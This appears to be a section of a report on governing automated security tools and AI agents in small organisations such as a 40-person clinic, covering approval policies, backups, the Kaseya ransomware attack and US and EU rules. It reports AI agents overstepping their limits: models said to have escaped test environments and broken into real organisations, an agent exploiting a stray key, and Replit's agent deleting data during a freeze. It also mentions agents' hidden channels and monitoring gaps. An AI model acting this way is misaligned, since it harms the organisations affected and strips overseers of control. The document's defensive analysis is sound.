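Approval screens usually describe the threat. A non-specialist could make better use of a screen that described the consequences of approving the action, such as "Isolating this computer will close the appointment book for 14 people. Someone used it four minutes ago." To generate this message, the tool needs a record of which people and programs depend on each machine. EDR software already collects much of this data.

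The support for this design is indirect. The design addresses Amit Shah's complaint about patch approvals, and staff could check the explanation against what they know. No experiment described so far has tested such a screen with office managers.

A payroll program that runs on the last Friday of each month sometimes goes 35 days between runs, so a tool that looks back only 30 days could report that nobody uses it. An approval screen that lists only what will stop working also pushes people towards refusing, so it needs to show what an attacker could do until the change is made.

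For a suspicious sign-in, the screen could display the question "Is Maria in Spain today?" The office manager would have to phone Maria on a known number, because a criminal who controls her mailbox could answer an email.

### An outside approver, and the Kaseya attack

A technician at a managed service provider or an analyst at a managed detection and response (MDR) service can judge the file, and MDR services do so at night as well. Outside review is the most promising arrangement for a small organisation, though professionals can also misjudge alerts, as Hospital C's provider did in Ireland. The analyst needs the client's list of essential systems.

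A more serious objection is that one provider's error or compromise can reach all its clients. On 2 July 2021, the Friday before an American holiday weekend, the ransomware group REvil attacked through Kaseya VSA, a program MSPs use to manage their clients' computers. The attackers exploited flaws in VSA servers that MSPs ran themselves, then used those servers to send clients' computers a fake update containing ransomware. Their commands first tried to switch off Microsoft Defender's real-time protection. They also put the ransomware in a folder that Kaseya had told customers to exclude from antivirus checks so that VSA would run properly.

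Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 direct customers, many of them managed service providers, and up to 1,500 downstream businesses, or roughly 25 for each direct customer. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its about 800 shops because a supplier of its tills used Kaseya's software. Kaseya obtained a working decryption key almost three weeks after the attack.

The Kaseya attack doesn't show that small firms would be safer without an MSP. Kaseya estimated that its customers served 800,000 to a million small businesses, so the attack reached at most about 0.2% of them. In the DSIT survey, 1% of British businesses had experienced ransomware within a year. If having an MSP cut a firm's own risk from 1% to 0.7%, its total risk would be lower even with an attack on Kaseya's scale every year. The comparison is rough, because the countries differ and the count is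 Kaseya's own. It also leaves out that victims of a shared attack all need the same technicians in the same week.

Much of the danger comes from giving the approver more access than approval requires. Someone using an account that can only confirm or reverse actions on a fixed list could wrongly isolate every client's computers, but couldn't install ransomware. VSA, by contrast, could run any command on every machine. Many MSPs need that level of access for other work, so a client should ask them to use separate accounts for approvals and administration. The client can also insist that neither account be able to delete the offline backup, and that the MSP try new policies on a few clients before applying them to all.

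### A second way in, and a copy that nobody can reach

An emergency administrator account is a second account with full rights that nobody uses for daily work. The operator keeps its password in a sealed envelope and a physical security key in a safe. Microsoft advises customers to have at least two such accounts and to exclude them from some of the policies that can lock people out.

Such an account would probably have let a locked-out office manager back in during the false alarm of April 2025, because Microsoft would have had no recent token to log for an unused account. But the account has full rights and fewer automatic protections, so anyone who opens the safe can take control of the firm's systems. Two people should get an alert whenever someone signs in. Somebody also needs to test the account twice a year to make sure the key still works before an emergency.

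An offline backup is a copy of the data on a disk that no computer can reach. If the firm swaps two disks every evening, one is always unplugged, and the firm loses at most about a day's work. This protects against ransomware, a security tool that deletes too much, and an AI agent like the one at PocketOS. It does not prevent an attacker from stealing the data. The newest copy may also already contain malware, so the firm needs older copies too.

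The operator can test a backup without any security knowledge by restoring it to a spare computer, opening the program and looking up a familiar record. Timing the test is worthwhile because copying two terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours. The security tool can also quarantine the restored program again immediately, as some of Webroot's customers found, so the provider may have to correct the detection first.

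### A one-page drill

Staff need the instructions on paper, since the computer that holds them may be the one that has failed. A single page could read:

1. Write down the time, the computer and the exact words on the screen.
2. If one computer is affected, disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on.
3. Ring the provider on the number printed here, not one from a web search.
4. Use a phone to see whether other organisations are reporting the same alarm.
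5. Change to paper records if the system is not back within 20 minutes.
6. Do not uninstall the security tool, restore a file or reinstall Windows until the provider agrees.

For the drill, a technician makes the appointment program unavailable on one computer, and the staff follow the page. The firm should measure how long they take to reach somebody who can restore it. If the provider needs 40 minutes to answer and the firm's policy allows ten, either the provider has to answer faster or the policy has to allow more time. A drill on a weekday morning gives little idea of what will happen in the middle of a weekend night, so one call each year should be outside working hours.

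### A policy for a clinic of 40 people

A hypothetical clinic has 40 staff, 30 computers and one server that holds its patient records. It is open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The practice manager is the operator, the head nurse is the deputy, and an MDR provider watches the alerts 24 hours a day.

| Action | Who decides | By when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file or isolate one ordinary computer | The tool | At once | The action stands, and the provider reviews it by 9 a.m. |
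| Delete a quarantined file | The provider | After 30 days | The file stays in quarantine |
| Take the same action on a fourth computer within an hour | The provider | 10 minutes | The tool continues if the program is new or something is encrypting files; otherwise it pauses |
| Cut the records server off from the internet | The tool | At once | The action stands |
| Isolate the records server completely, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | The provider, after ringing the manager or deputy | 10 minutes | The tool isolates it |
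| Isolate the records server completely, at night | The tool | At once | The action stands, and the provider rings the manager at 7 a.m. |
| Lock a staff account | The tool | At once | The account stays locked until the provider has spoken to its owner |
| Lock the manager's administrator account | The provider | 10 minutes | The tool locks it, and the manager uses the emergency account |
| Install a security fix on the server | The provider | 3 days, or 1 day if attackers are already using the flaw | The fix installs at night, after a backup |
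| Add an exclusion or switch off protection | The provider and the manager together | Next working day | Nothing changes; every exclusion ends after 30 days |
| Anything else that an AI agent proposes | The provider | No limit | The agent does nothing |

The last column matters most because, without it, the tool will follow the vendor's default when nobody answers a question. This will be fairly common even with a deputy. If the manager answers 80% of calls within ten minutes and the deputy answers 70%, neither will answer in that time on 6% of calls, and more often if they attend the same meetings.

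The time limits are short because attackers are getting faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports a CISA alert of 30 November 2026 on AI frameworks that carry out attacks. CISA found that these frameworks use familiar techniques on familiar weaknesses, but work faster and attack more organisations. This makes waiting until the next morning even riskier than before.

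The least comfortable choice is to isolate the records server during opening hours if nobody answers. On the figures given earlier, this is right when the chance of a real attack is above 23%. Those figures count only money, but a doctor may need to check a patient's allergies while the server is isolated. To reduce this danger, the clinic can print the day's appointments each morning, with each patient's allergies and current medicines. This may be easier than improving anyone's judgement. If the printout also halves the cost of a false isolation, to £3,000, the threshold drops to 13%.

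Exclusions have expiry dates because nobody complains about one that is too wide, so it could otherwise stay in place unnoticed. Any computer attached to a medical device needs its own entry in the policy, listing the scanning times and exclusions from the manufacturer's manual.

Some products can't enforce all of this. In Defender for Business, for example, the automation setting is fixed. The clinic should therefore show its provider the table before signing a contract and ask which rows the product can enforce and which depend on a person remembering them.

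### The October 2026 practices for AI agents

The most detailed official advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST (the US standards agency), NSA and CISA. It calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the government's preferred term. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations.

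*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices under five stages. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers", which would include a clinic whose security product contains such an agent.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What a 40-person clinic can do |
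|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls and trained staff | Limit the agent's access, write down its permitted actions and run the drill |
| Detect | Monitoring, and checks on the monitors | Very little itself; ask the provider who watches the agent |
| Respond | Keep evidence and shut the agent down | Know where the stop control is, and avoid wiping computers |
| Recover | Strengthen containment before a restart | Keep the agent off until the provider explains what happened |
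| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | Ring the provider, affected patients and the relevant authority |

Several recommendations from NIST, NSA and CISA suit a small organisation well. They advise giving an agent only the access it needs, stating the limits of its task and preparing a policy with intended responses to defined scenarios. The clinic's table is a simple version of such a policy. The agencies also advise assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, much as the PocketOS agent did with a stray key.

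Other points are beyond a clinic's abilities, since it can't attack its own controls to test them, build single-use infrastructure or search for hidden channels through which agents communicate. It has to rely on the vendor for these and may have no way to check them. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, although Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading AI companies rely on them almost entirely. The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. In a clinic, someone responsible for the patients should likewise be the one to restart the agent.

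The agencies' definition of an incident covers "significant uninstructed actions" that break the operator's limits. It excludes the failure a small organisation is most likely to meet, where an agent stays within its limits but makes a mistake, such as locking the bookkeeper's account over a holiday sign-in. If a criminal's email tricks an agent into deleting files, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count the trick as the primary cause of an SI control incident. Replit's agent deleted data during a freeze, which would clearly fit the definition.

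Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection directly concerns small organisations, which are much more likely to be victims of an escaped agent than to train one. The agencies ask developers to open channels for outside reports and to coordinate with affected parties, but a clinic can't use those channels if it doesn't know whose agent has broken in.

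Earlier guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from Australia's intelligence partners, fits a small operator's situation better. TinyFish quotes their central recommendation, to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. For a clinic, that could mean leaving an agent's optional repair functions switched off.

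### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight that might seem to fit security tools. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

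Neither article covers ordinary antivirus software, because both apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives AI that monitors an electricity grid's network for attacks as an example of a system that is not high-risk. The category also applies only if the user is a designated "critical entity" and the system helps to run digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, none of which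 includes a clinic's patient records.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains in a footnote that Recital 55 excludes cybersecurity components only in the context of critical infrastructure. Inside a regulated product, such a component can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, and the Commission counts false positives as failures. A heart monitor might therefore be high-risk if its built-in machine-learning malware detector could freeze the display and the monitor needs an outside body's approval.

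Antivirus software that a clinic buys and installs on its office computers isn't part of such a product. Purely financial loss, such as a missed payroll, doesn't count as endangerment. Recital 55 is therefore only a small part of why Articles 14 and 26 don't cover these tools. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and such software can remove a program just as thoroughly as a learned model can.

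The two articles also do not apply to anyone yet. According to Cooley, a law firm, the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

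Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities that use them have until August 2030 to comply. A public hospital may therefore eventually have duties for some of its AI systems even if a private clinic using the same old software is exempt.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, is more relevant to these tools. It classes software that finds, removes or quarantines malware as an "important" product, which must pass stricter checks before sale than most software. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026.

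The Act will require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone them. The Act doesn't settle whether full automation is a secure default. A vendor could argue that a tool is more secure if it stops attacks by itself, but a customer could object that a false positive might take down a server.

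The duty on updates also may not cover new detection rules, because it concerns fixes for weaknesses in the product and a new rule isn't clearly such a fix. A vendor might therefore let customers postpone new versions of the program, as CrowdStrike did in 2024, and still send rules to every computer at once. The Act's list of essential requirements mentions neither staged rollouts nor a command for undoing wrong removals.

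### Duties on vendors or on operators

It usually takes less work for a vendor to prevent a fault than for its customers to catch it. If 10,000 small firms each spent an hour a month checking one vendor's updates, they would spend 10,000 hours a month and still miss most faults. A few hundred hours of extra testing at the vendor would protect all of them. But vendors have limited financial reasons to do this testing, since their contracts often cap what they owe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a clinic can't use it to recover lost business.

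A vendor that owed damages for each harmless program its tool removed, but nothing for attacks it missed, would have good reason to make the tool less sensitive. Customers would then have fewer false alarms but more ransomware. Requiring vendors to follow safe procedures instead mostly avoids this problem. A vendor can test each rule on a working computer, release it in stages and supply an undo command without changing what the tool detects, though staged release delays protection for some customers.

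Operators' duties should match what they can do. If a rule like Article 26 applied to a 40-person clinic's antivirus, the clinic could pay for a competent outside analyst or name an untrained manager on a form. Naming the manager would make nobody safer, and the manager would take the blame for a fault they could not have recognised. It is more reasonable to expect the clinic to name its essential systems, keep a second way into them, test its backups and make sure somebody answers the phone. No vendor can do these things for it. Better vendors would not have been enough at the HSE, where the alerts were correct.

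Providers that act for many small organisations should have stricter duties than any one of their clients, because they have the expertise and could halt all their clients' work at once. The EU's NIS2 directive on cyber security covers managed service providers, but it generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. A provider with 20 staff could therefore run the security tools of 200 clinics and have no duties under the directive.
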